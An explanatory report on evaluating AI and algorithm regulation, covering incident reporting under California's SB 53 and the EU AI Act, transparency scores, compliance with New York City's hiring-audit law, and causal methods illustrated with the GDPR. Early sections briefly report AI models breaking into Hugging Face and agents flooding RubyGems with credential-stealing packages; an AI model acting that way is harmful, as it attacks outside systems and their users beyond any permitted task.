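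Observable events would be a better measure than judgements about catastrophic risk, because companies are more likely to count them the same way. But widening the definition of a reportable incident would immediately raise the recorded count. If California changes the definition in 2027, Cal OES should mark which reports would have qualified under the old one, so that evaluators can still compare 2026 with later years.

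### What the EU's duty has delivered

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. It is unclear whether that duty covered this incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that it did, while *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), a post on a training company's website, raises the possibility that it did not.

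The dispute depends on a definition of "serious incident" that legislators wrote for AI systems and did not adapt when they added rules for models. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits, and Herbosch notes that "property" appears to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed both add serious cybersecurity breaches. But the guidelines do not bind companies or courts, and they do not explicitly cover attacks by a model, as opposed to attacks on one.

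It is also unclear which models the duty covers, because the Act generally applies to models on the EU market. The main model in the break-in was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI publicly released a second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 9 July, after the incident had begun. Herbosch thinks Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the Act. A future break-in involving only internal models might fall outside it.

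In another incident, in May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI did not file a formal report on it, but said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a third incident, a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The company therefore reported one or two of the three publicly known incidents. Three incidents are far too few to estimate a reporting rate, but they show that formal reports do not cover every incident.

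The Commission sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Among other questions, the Commission asked how many incidents had happened (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). It would have had little need to ask if the reporting duty had already given it a reliable number.

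The EU's duty still has some merit, since it produced a report on the Hugging Face break-in and California's did not. The code of practice also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives companies less reason to stay silent. In an open letter to EU leaders, critics object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims.

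Outside investigators can help with verification only if they have enough freedom. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only external investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

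### A score that changed with its indicators

Scoring developers on what they publish avoids some of these problems, because anyone can check the documents. The best-known example is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere score leading AI developers out of 100. A developer gets a point for each indicator it satisfies, such as disclosing where its training data came from.

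| Edition | Average score | Developers scored | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 10 | Original 100 |
| May 2024 | 58 | 14 | Same 100, but developers could submit information themselves |
| December 2025 | About 40 | 13 | Substantially revised |

The 21-point rise and the 18-point fall that followed don't measure changes in openness alone, because the scoring process and the set of companies also changed. In 2024 the researchers invited developers to submit information, and some of what they submitted was new, which explains part of the rise. In 2025 the researchers set stricter indicators and scored several companies for the first time, including xAI and DeepSeek. Adding companies can lower the average even if no company has become more secretive.

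To separate these causes, an evaluator would score the same companies' old documents on the new indicators. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group of companies scored 58 on the old indicators in 2024, and the same documents score 45 on the new ones. If the companies score 40 on the new indicators a year later, 13 points of the fall come from the change in indicators and 5 from the companies' behaviour.

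The overall average also combines subjects with very different scores. In the 2024 edition, major companies averaged 34% on training data, 31% on risk mitigation and 15% on the effects of their models after release, according to Mondaq's *California Releases Comprehensive Report for AI Governance*. The training-data score is the relevant one for California's training-data law. The December 2025 edition is a good baseline for that law and for SB 53, since both began to apply a few weeks later. Some companies had probably begun to prepare by December, so the 2024 edition is a useful second baseline.

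### What to record before the application date

An evaluator who doesn't record the baseline before the rule applies usually cannot reconstruct it. Companies delete logs and replace web pages, and an employer that replaces an old bias audit with a new one removes the earlier result from public view. Developers also withdraw old models, so outsiders can no longer test them. Asking people later what they used to do is a poor substitute, because they forget and a company that now has a legal duty has a reason to describe its past practice favourably. Some facts were never recorded because nobody was required to record them.

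For most AI rules, it would be worth archiving at least the following:

- a list of the organisations the rule will cover, and of similar ones it will not
- dated copies of their public documents, including pages that say nothing about AI
- the responses of current systems to a fixed set of test inputs
- existing figures on complaints, incidents and use, with the definitions behind them
- a survey of what companies do now, with questions that the evaluator can repeat word for word

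Customers may need a vendor's permission to test an AI product. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that nearly signed a licence for an AI product that would have barred the school from any "test or review" of the system. Last-minute negotiations removed the clause. Without that change, the school could not have collected a baseline. Government rules, by contrast, require US federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to monitor it afterwards. Agencies that keep the test results could use them as baselines.

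The number of tests matters as well as their content. In simulations with 1,650 small AI models, Goyal and colleagues found that an auditor's estimate of the gap between two groups depended more on data and computing power than on access to the model's inner workings. Too little data can also create an apparent gap. Suppose a hiring tool selects exactly half of the men and half of the women in the long run. If an evaluator tests 50 applications from each group, chance alone will produce an average gap of about 8 percentage points, in one direction or the other. With 5,000 from each group, the average gap is about 0.8 points. An evaluator with a small baseline and a large follow-up could therefore report that the rule had nearly eliminated a bias that never existed. The baseline and follow-up should use samples of the same size.

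On 5 December 2026, evaluators had less than four weeks left to collect a baseline for Colorado's new law, and almost a year for the EU's rules on hiring and credit systems. Uuk reports that the Commission is asking organisations that use high-risk systems to try out a draft template for the fundamental rights assessments that some of them must complete from December 2027. These trials could provide an early record of practice, though organisations that volunteer are probably more careful than most.

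### When companies are judged by the measure

A measure tends to become less informative once companies have something to gain or lose from it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles Goodhart. This can happen without anyone lying. A company that wants a better transparency score will work first on the indicators that are easiest to satisfy, so its score will rise faster than its openness.

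SB 53's quarterly summaries are open to the same problem. LawAI points out that a developer can limit what Cal OES learns by assessing its internal risks less thoroughly. If officials treated a short list of risks as a sign of safety, the developer with the least thorough assessment would appear safest.

Developers can also manipulate an audit outright. In a second experiment, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer that answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the model's inner workings was decisive in detecting this deception, though it had mattered less in the fairness experiment. An auditor with enough access for the baseline may therefore need more once companies have learned to game the test.

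Evaluators can slow this decline by keeping part of the measure secret. Suppose an evaluator publishes 100 indicators and privately tracks another 20 on the same subjects. If scores on both sets start at 40%, and two years later have risen to 70% on the published set and 45% on the private one, most of the apparent gain is probably specific to the published indicators. The evaluator has to choose the private indicators before the rule applies, and can use them only until companies find out what they are.

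## Checking whether the rule is followed

A compliance rate is the number of organisations that do what a rule requires divided by the number the rule covers. Researchers have counted the employers complying with New York City's Local Law 144 several times since enforcement began in July 2023, but nobody knows how many employers the law covers, because each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to its hiring software.

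### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to tools that produce a simple result about a candidate, such as a score or a recommendation, and that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", in the words of City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021). The city's enforcement agency, DCWP, narrowed this phrase in its 2023 rules. A tool counts only if the employer does one of the following:

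- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including human judgement

Suppose two employers rent the same software for scoring CVs. The first gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and gives work experience and a written test 30% each. The second gives experience 40%, and the score and the test 30% each. The first employer must commission an audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The second has no duties under the law, although the software may affect its applicants almost as much.

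Neither applicants nor researchers can see these weights. The employer can also change them, and so move its tool outside the law without replacing it. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues knew of no product that fully replaced human judgement in hiring, so whether the law applied depended on how much the tool assisted that judgement.

The penalties give employers only a limited reason to publish when in doubt. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. They point out that a discrimination case can cost an employer much more, so not publishing may be the smaller financial risk.

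### The first search for audits

Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job. The students searched between 24 October and 9 November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then verified what the students had found and emailed employers to ask what the search had missed.

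| Employers | Number searched | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The count of notices may be too low, because the students did not apply for jobs and so could not see notices that employers send to applicants. The share of employers with audits could be higher in the sample than among employers in general, because the researchers drew the sample from a list that included companies they already knew had published an audit. Most of the others hire Cornell graduates, so the study covers few employers that mainly hire for manual work.

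Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. A count of published audits would miss this effect of the law on hiring.

### Why more waiting would not help

Under null compliance, outsiders cannot tell why an employer is silent. Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations. For each, the table adds whether it would involve a violation and whether it is likely to disappear as the law gets older.

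| Explanation | Violation? | Likely to disappear with time? |
|---|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool | Yes |
| It has decided that its tool falls outside the law | Only if it is wrong | No |
| It is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime | Yes |
| It has an audit but withholds it | Yes, if it uses the tool | No |
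| It sends its notices by email or post | No | No |
| It has published the documents where few people would find them | Possibly, because the rules require a "clear and conspicuous" place | No |

Two of the seven explanations would probably become less common with time alone, as employers learn about a law and more auditors enter the market. The other five could be just as common after ten years as after four months.

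The compliance rate depends heavily on how many employers used a covered tool, which is unknown. If 20 of the 267 employers with jobs in the city used one, the 14 published audits would mean that 70% of those users complied with that duty. If 200 used one, the rate would be 7%. A second search a year later would not show whether compliance had improved, because a rise to 28 audits could mean that the compliance rate had doubled or that twice as many employers were using covered tools.

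Only employers have the information needed to learn the denominator, so someone has to get it from them. The city could require every employer above a certain size to declare each year whether it uses hiring software and how much weight it gives the results. An employer that didn't answer would then be breaking the rule, whatever software it used. DCWP could also pick employers at random and ask for their records. Suppose it picked 100 and found that 40 used a covered tool and 10 of those had published an audit. The estimated compliance rate would be 10 / 40 = 25%, and the city could know this within months.

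Wright and colleagues accept that regulators often let companies judge whether a rule applies to them. This discretion causes more trouble under Local Law 144 because the law relies on job seekers and other outsiders to act on what employers publish. A tax authority also lets people calculate what they owe, but it can inspect their accounts.

California's SB 53 has the same gap, because outsiders could not tell whether the main model in the Hugging Face break-in was large enough for the law to cover it.

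### What auditors saw

Auditors see results that employers never publish. Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations and obtained 16 interviews for *Auditing Work*. According to Wright and colleagues, who drew on these interviews, several audit firms had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. People in the industry also said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market had impact ratios below the 0.8 threshold that US agencies use.

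The published audits look much better. Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios in the 13 different reports that employers had posted, and only nine were below 0.8. If the auditors' impression is right, employers mostly publish the favourable results. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. It did not reply to the researchers, and it may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

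The auditors' accounts call for some caution. Audit firms may also sell advice on reducing bias, so they benefit if people believe bias is common. Some auditors declined an interview, and the large consulting firms were not doing these audits at the time. Still, the interviews are good evidence that at least some silence is deliberate, which a search of websites could not establish.

Groves and colleagues also found wide disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor. DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. Its rules mainly restrict whom an auditor may work for or have a financial interest in, and do not specify skills or methods. Two employers could therefore both comply even if their audits differed greatly in quality.

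### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting 116 audits from 44 reports (one report can cover several tools or jobs). Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had published an audit. According to an industry report, more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, though the law may not cover much of that software.

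Gerchick and colleagues report that 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, compared with nine out of 386 ratios (2.3%) in the earlier study. Much of the difference comes from counting audits instead of individual ratios. DCWP's sample audit contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two. If each had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.977^23, or about 41%. Ratios in the same audit are not independent, so this is only a rough check, but it shows why an evaluator should decide in advance whether to count ratios or audits.

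Some low ratios are also based on very few people. In DCWP's sample audit, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids such swings but hides what happens to small groups. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly ratios for Indigenous groups.

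#### Missing demographic data

Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some of the people the tool had assessed. In several audits, the people with missing information far outnumbered the rest. Auditors may not guess sex or race from names or photographs, because NYC DCWP forbids inferred data. They leave these applicants out of the calculation and report how many there were.

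Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the omission could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate must lie between

*s* / (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*).

The lower figure would be correct if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group and the tool rejected every one, and the higher figure would be correct if it selected them all instead.

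In the audit where a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. If another 20 applicants did not state their sex, and all of them were women, the selection rate for women could be as low as 40 / 120 = 0.33 if none of the 20 advanced, or as high as 60 / 120 = 0.5 if all of them did. If the rate for men stays at 0.5, the impact ratio for women is between 0.67 and 1, so the published figure of 0.8 is compatible with either a serious disparity or no disparity.

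In the audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 on this calculation. The researchers recognised that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Both figures include every ratio that could be below 0.8 given the missing data, so they are not estimates of how many tools are biased.

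#### Scores, test data and shared results

Many hiring tools score candidates without selecting anyone. For these, the audit reports the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. The impact ratio then compares the scoring rates of different groups. That ratio can differ greatly from what happens in hiring, because employers choose their own cut-off.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 48 / 52 = 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 14 of them men, the impact ratio for interviews is 6 / 14 = 0.43. The employer could publish the 0.92 and comply with the law.

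An auditor may use test data when there are too few real applications, and 16% of the reports did so. DCWP sets no requirements for such data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. Neither audit can show much about how its tool treats real people.

An employer can also rely on an audit that pools data from several companies if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results in reports from different employers, including JetBlue and Pfizer. Pooling may be a legitimate reason for the match, but readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

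Vendors sometimes claimed much more than their audits could support. One wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", though the public version of the audit did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. An evaluator who asked vendors how fair their products were would collect many statements like this, so it is better to ask for the figures behind them.

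### How well the city checked

The New York State Comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, was the first detailed look at the enforcement agency itself. It covered the first two years of enforcement, July 2023 to June 2025. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the state's auditors interviewed officials, read DCWP's procedures, made test calls to the city's 311 hotline and repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts bias audits and so gains from stricter enforcement.

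DCWP had found one problem among the 32 companies. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted the results. According to DLA Piper, DCWP had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

The auditors found 17 potential violations among 32 companies. This does not mean that 53% of the companies broke the law, because the violations were not confirmed and one company may account for several. The sample also came from lists of companies with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review therefore did not cover employers that had published no audit, where the most serious violations would be.

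The complaints system worked badly too. The hotline misrouted 75% of the auditors' test calls, so they never reached DCWP. Hotline staff told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law, which suggests some staff did not know how to handle these complaints.

DCWP received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in two years, according to Hoodline (2026). This could mean that employers were complying, that applicants did not know a tool had assessed them, or that their complaints did not reach DCWP. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), Mayuga told the City Council in June 2025 that DCWP had not received a significant number of complaints. She also said that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, that it had received no new resources for the law, and that it would continue an "education-first approach".

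In its reply to the state's auditors, DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It may well have seen none, but an agency that receives two complaints and otherwise reviews only companies that have published audits would see no such evidence even if most employers were ignoring the law.

DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, better tracking of cases, more technical help, and monitoring of the annual audits. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had listed. Timko and Schmidt note that it might still investigate some of those potential violations.

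The promised changes should improve how DCWP handles the cases that reach it. The refusals matter more for measuring compliance, because null compliance persists as long as nobody examines silent employers. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but the state's auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely tried it.

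### What changed in 2026

Soon after the audit, at about the start of 2026, Samuel Levine became commissioner of DCWP. He had previously run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and notes that he can issue subpoenas. In the autumn he set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). This is a clear departure from the previous year's approach, which put education first.

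In May 2026 a City Council member introduced a bill to create an office with an online complaint portal. The office could recommend enforcement or refer cases to other agencies. An earlier bill would have given the city regular evidence on Local Law 144 by setting up a working group to review its enforcement and report every two years. That bill lapsed at the end of the 2024–2025 session, according to the New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 1003* (2024).

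It is harder to say whether employers had felt any difference by late 2026. In August, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reviewed recent developments in AI and employment law, and its item on Local Law 144 was still the December 2025 audit. A new commissioner and a larger budget change what the agency can do, but an evaluator would need quarterly counts of inspections, violations and fines to find out when enforcement became stricter.

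If inspections increase in 2027 and more employers then publish audits, the rise in publication would be evidence about the inspections as well as the law itself. It would be useful to repeat the 2023 search now, with the same employers and 30-minute limit, to record how many publish audits before any increase in inspections.

### What two years could not show about discrimination

By mid-2025 there was good evidence that implementation had gone poorly. Few employers had published anything, many of the published audits were weak, and the agency had missed most of the problems that the state's auditors found. This evidence does not show whether employers discriminated more or less than they would have without the law.

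Nobody can answer that question from the published ratios, even if they improve. Suppose ten employers publish audits in the first year, five with an impact ratio of 0.7 and five with 0.9, for an average of 0.8. In the second year, three of the employers with a ratio of 0.7 stop publishing, and no employer changes how it hires. The published average still rises to (2 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.9) / 7 ≈ 0.84, because it includes fewer of the low ratios.

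Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports for 2023, but found matching 2024 reports for only 13 of them. The other 12 employers or vendors may have broken the yearly audit rule, stopped using the tool, decided that the law did not apply to them, or put the new report somewhere else.

Comparing the 13 pairs of reports is also difficult. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the year before, so any difference could not reflect a change in hiring. Others mixed old and new data. It was unclear from the reports whether the tool had changed substantially, and in 86% of all audits the researchers could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, though the law requires that date. A ratio might rise from 0.78 to 0.85 because the vendor fixed the software, different people applied, or the auditor chose different data.

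Another five years of the same reports would have the same faults. A study of discrimination would need records of individual applications from before and after the law, both from employers that published audits and from those that did not. It would also need to compare these employers with others outside the city, to estimate what would have happened without the law.

Better reports would still make such a study easier. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send each audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them in one place in a standard format, and that old audits stay online. The team lost one report because someone removed it before they had saved a proper copy. They also want each audit to give the tool's version number and the period its data covers. These changes wouldn't identify the employers that report nothing, but they would let a researcher follow the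 others from year to year.

### Registers of government algorithms

Governments also make rules for their own use of algorithms, and for these rules the total needed to calculate a compliance rate is partly known. A city has a list of its agencies and can order each one to report, even if it uses no such tools. An agency that doesn't reply is plainly failing to comply, but a wrong reply is harder to catch, as with the high-risk systems that California failed to report in 2025.

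New York City's agencies must report their algorithmic tools every year under a different law, Local Law 35. A city spokesperson said the March 2026 report documented a record number of tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). Part of the increase could come from agencies reporting more of the tools they already had. Route Fifty describes the city as relying on agencies to report their own tools. The State Comptroller audited the city's AI governance in 2026, a year after finding that New York State had no effective framework for AI in state agencies.

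Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an impact assessment before using an automated decision system, and to publish the result. The assessment is a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels, with stricter duties at higher levels. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard calls for public bodies to publish a record of how a tool works and why they use it. This is mandatory for central government departments when the tool is within the standard's scope.

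These rules produce different evidence. A Canadian assessment should exist before the system makes any decisions, so it can serve as part of a baseline. An inventory like New York's usually lists tools already in use, so it is more useful for counting them than for learning what they changed. All three rely on officials to recognise that the rule covers a tool, which makes null compliance possible. An official who regards a scoring system as a simple spreadsheet will not file a record, and the public record will look the same as if the system did not exist.

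New York City has also ordered its technology department to study how algorithmic and hiring tools affect city employees, including how the city hires them (City of New York, *Local Law 25 of 2026*, 2026). The department must report within three months of finishing the study, but the law sets no deadline for finishing it.

A government pays for most of its software and keeps the invoices, so an auditor can compare them with its registers. If an agency has bought a tool that ranks job applicants but its entry in the inventory is empty, the auditor can find the omission this way. Such a check is rarely possible with private employers.

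## Finding out what would have happened without the rule

Even if every employer obeyed Local Law 144 and hiring became fairer, an evaluator would need to estimate what would have happened without the law before crediting it. That estimate can come from the regulated organisations before the rule took effect, from similar organisations that the rule does not cover, or from choosing at random which organisations officials inspect.

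### Six methods

A before-and-after comparison uses the level before the rule as the estimate of what would have happened without it. The estimated effect of the rule therefore includes the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime.

An interrupted time series instead compares what happened after the rule with a projection of the earlier trend. Suppose monthly complaints about hiring software fell steadily from 100 to 76 in the year before a rule applied, and stood at 46 a year later. If the earlier trend had continued, they would have fallen by another 24, to 52, so the rule's estimated effect is a reduction of 6 complaints a month. A before-and-after comparison would put the reduction at 30.

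Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in an unregulated group from the change in a regulated one. It relies on the "parallel trends" assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Researchers check whether the groups moved together before the rule. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but this cannot prove it. When places adopt a rule at different dates, a standard calculation may use early adopters as the comparison for late ones, which gives misleading results if the rule's effect on the early adopters is still growing.

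A synthetic control replaces the comparison group with a weighted mix of other places. If 60% of one state's complaint rate plus 40% of another's closely matched Colorado's rate for several years before its law took effect, the same mix can be used afterward to estimate what Colorado's rate would have been without the law. The match has to hold for a long time, because many mixes will fit a few months of data by luck.

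Many laws apply only to companies above a certain size. If a rule covers companies with at least 50 employees, an evaluator can compare those that have 50 to 54 employees with those that have 45 to 49. The result may not hold for much larger companies, such as those with 5,000 employees.

With randomised inspection, an agency chooses by lottery which organisations to check. The inspected and uninspected organisations are then similar on average, so a later difference between them is probably due to the inspections. This measures the effect of inspecting, which may be smaller or larger than the effect of having the rule.

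The periods in this table are rough minimums, assuming monthly data.

| Method | Key assumption | Data before | Data after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after | Nothing else changed the measure | One reading | One reading, from the same season |
| Interrupted time series | The earlier trend would have continued | 12 months, preferably 24 | A few months for a sudden jump, 12 for a change in trend |
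| Difference-in-differences | Parallel trends, and no effect of the rule on the comparison group | One reading per group, or about 12 months to check the trends | One reading, or 12 months if the effect is gradual |
| Synthetic control | The mix would have kept matching, and the rule does not affect the places in it | 24 months or more | As long as the effect takes to appear |
| Legal threshold | Organisations just above and below are alike and did not choose their side | None, though one reading helps to check that they were alike | One reading, once companies have had time to comply |
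| Randomised inspection | Inspections do not affect the organisations left out | None, though a baseline makes the estimate more precise | Several months, so that organisations can respond |

One measurement before a disclosure rule and one after can be enough to judge it if the rule takes effect all at once. *Overcoming Language Barriers* (2025) compared what website privacy policies disclosed in August 2023 and October 2023, before and after a revised Swiss privacy law took effect. It used EU websites as the comparison and found that disclosure rose mainly on websites aimed at Swiss users. The same design would suit any AI rule that requires companies to publish something by a fixed date.

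Effects on outcomes may take longer to appear. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studied the launch of an AI tool with 65 weeks of data before it and 11 weeks after, using Australia as the comparison for three other countries. The wording of petitions changed, but their outcomes did not improve. Eleven weeks was long enough to detect the change in wording but may have been too short to detect a slower effect on outcomes.

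### A worked example: the GDPR and online trackers

The choice of method can reverse a finding. Online trackers are software in a website that collects data about its visitors, often across many sites. The GDPR restricted them from May 2018, usually by requiring the visitor's consent. Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, followed 294 website publishers from May 2017 to December 2019, covering 12 months before the rule and 20 after. They stopped there because a Californian privacy law that began in January 2020 could have made the GDPR's effect harder to isolate. They classed 67 publishers as subject to the GDPR and used the other 227 as the comparison group.

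| Average trackers per publisher | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated group | 16.61 | 22.77 | +6.16 |
| Comparison group | 9.26 | 19.37 | +10.10 |
| Gap between the groups | 7.35 | 3.40 | −3.95 |

The GDPR is estimated to have reduced tracking, even though the regulated group's trackers rose by 37% (top row). The comparison group added about 10 trackers in the same period. If the regulated group had done the same, it would have reached 16.61 + 10.10 = 26.71. It reached 22.77, so the estimated effect is a fall of 3.95 trackers, or 3.95 / 26.71 = 14.8%. A reader who saw only the top row would conclude that the law had failed or even backfired.

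Miller and colleagues got the same figure from a regression that allows for fixed differences between publishers and between months. The 95% confidence interval runs from −7.08 to −0.82, so the data are compatible with a fall of anywhere from less than one tracker to about seven.

The groups' unequal starting levels make the size of the effect even less certain. The calculation assumes that, without the GDPR, both groups would have added the same *number* of trackers, but they might have grown at the same *rate* instead. The comparison group's average rose from 9.26 to 19.37 trackers, a factor of 2.09. At that rate, the regulated group would have reached about 34.7 trackers, so the GDPR's effect would be a reduction of 12 trackers, or 34%. When the researchers repeated their analysis on a logarithmic scale, which compares proportional changes, they found a drop of 0.490, equivalent to a fall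 of about 39%.

The gap might also have narrowed without any law, because a publisher with 17 trackers may have less use for another one than a publisher with nine. If the regulated group would have added only six trackers anyway, the GDPR had no effect. The researchers found no sign that the two groups' trends differed in the months before May 2018. This is reassuring, but the check covers only one year, and the comparison group's average doubled afterwards. The estimated effect is much smaller than that increase, so it depends heavily on the assumption that whatever caused the doubling affected both groups equally.

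The paper's other estimates vary widely. Leaving out March to June 2018, when some publishers may have been complying early, gives a fall of 4.5 trackers, and a version of the synthetic control method gives a fall of 5.3. A much larger sample of 29,735 publishers, not all of which appeared in every month, gives a fall of only 1.1 or 0.8, depending on how the researchers decided which publishers were European. Smaller websites probably have fewer trackers to remove, which could explain part of the difference. The estimate of about four trackers fits the 294 publishers well but not the web as a whole. All the estimates show a fall, so the GDPR probably did reduce tracking compared with what would have happened without it.

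### Three obstacles

The economist Garrett Johnson reviewed the first five years of GDPR research in *Economic research on privacy regulation* (2023) and identified three problems that make the law hard to study. All three apply to AI rules too.

#### No clean comparison group

The GDPR covers most of Europe and foreign companies that serve people there, such as a Canadian shop that delivers to France. Other companies may extend their European practices to customers everywhere because running one system is cheaper than running two. These spillovers leave few companies unaffected by the law.

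A spillover can bias the result in either direction. If the comparison group also cuts its trackers because of the law, difference-in-differences will understate the effect. If activity moves from one group to the other, the method will overstate it. Suppose Europe and the United States would each have had 100 investments in start-ups without a European law, and the law leads investors to move 10 of them from Europe to the United States. Europe now has 90 and the United States 110. Europe lost 10 investments, but difference-in-differences would estimate a loss of 20 because it measures the gap between the two.

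Miller and colleagues tested for spillovers by comparing EU users on EU websites with US users on non-EU websites, whom the GDPR should affect least. They estimated a fall of 2.9 trackers, which was no larger than the fall in the main comparison. It should have been larger if spillovers had been hiding part of the effect in the main comparison.

Johnson describes several ways around the problem. Some researchers used companies that run a separate website for each country. Others compared the same websites with themselves a year earlier, which rules out spillovers but assumes that both years would have followed the same course without the law. Researchers can also compare organisations that are more and less exposed to the law, such as industries that sell a large share of their output to the EU and industries that sell a small share.

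#### Uneven compliance and enforcement

Most firms in one survey said they were not yet compliant when enforcement of the GDPR began, and national regulators differed in strictness and resources. Johnson notes that regulators did not fine websites and their technology suppliers until the end of 2020. The tracker study's data end a year earlier, so it measured the GDPR before publishers had seen any fines in their own industry.

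*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that a developer might rationally break California's training-data law because publishing the required facts could expose it to more serious copyright or privacy claims.

Low compliance also makes an effect hard to detect. If only one covered employer in 20 published an audit, a gain of 0.10 in those employers' impact ratios would raise the average across all covered employers by only 0.10 / 20 = 0.005.

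#### A rule that changes the data

Under the GDPR, people who refuse consent can disappear from a website's statistics. A fall in recorded visits may therefore mean fewer visits or just fewer records. AI rules more often add records, as when increased reporting raises incident counts.

The best remedy is a data source that the rule does not affect. Miller and colleagues took their tracker counts from users of a privacy tool called Ghostery, not from the publishers. They also checked that the number of Ghostery users had not changed significantly after the GDPR.

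### City and state borders

A difference-in-differences comparison of employers in New York City with employers across the border in New Jersey could underestimate the effect of Local Law 144, because both groups may rent the same software. Suppose the law led vendors to improve their tools for all clients, which raised impact ratios by 0.05 everywhere, and pressure on local employers added another 0.01 in the city. The comparison would find an effect of 0.01, when the true effect in the city was 0.06.

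An evaluator could instead compare vendors that earn half their revenue in New York with vendors that have few clients there. If the first group improved its tools more, that would be evidence of an effect that the border comparison misses. The evaluator would need sales figures, which vendors rarely publish.

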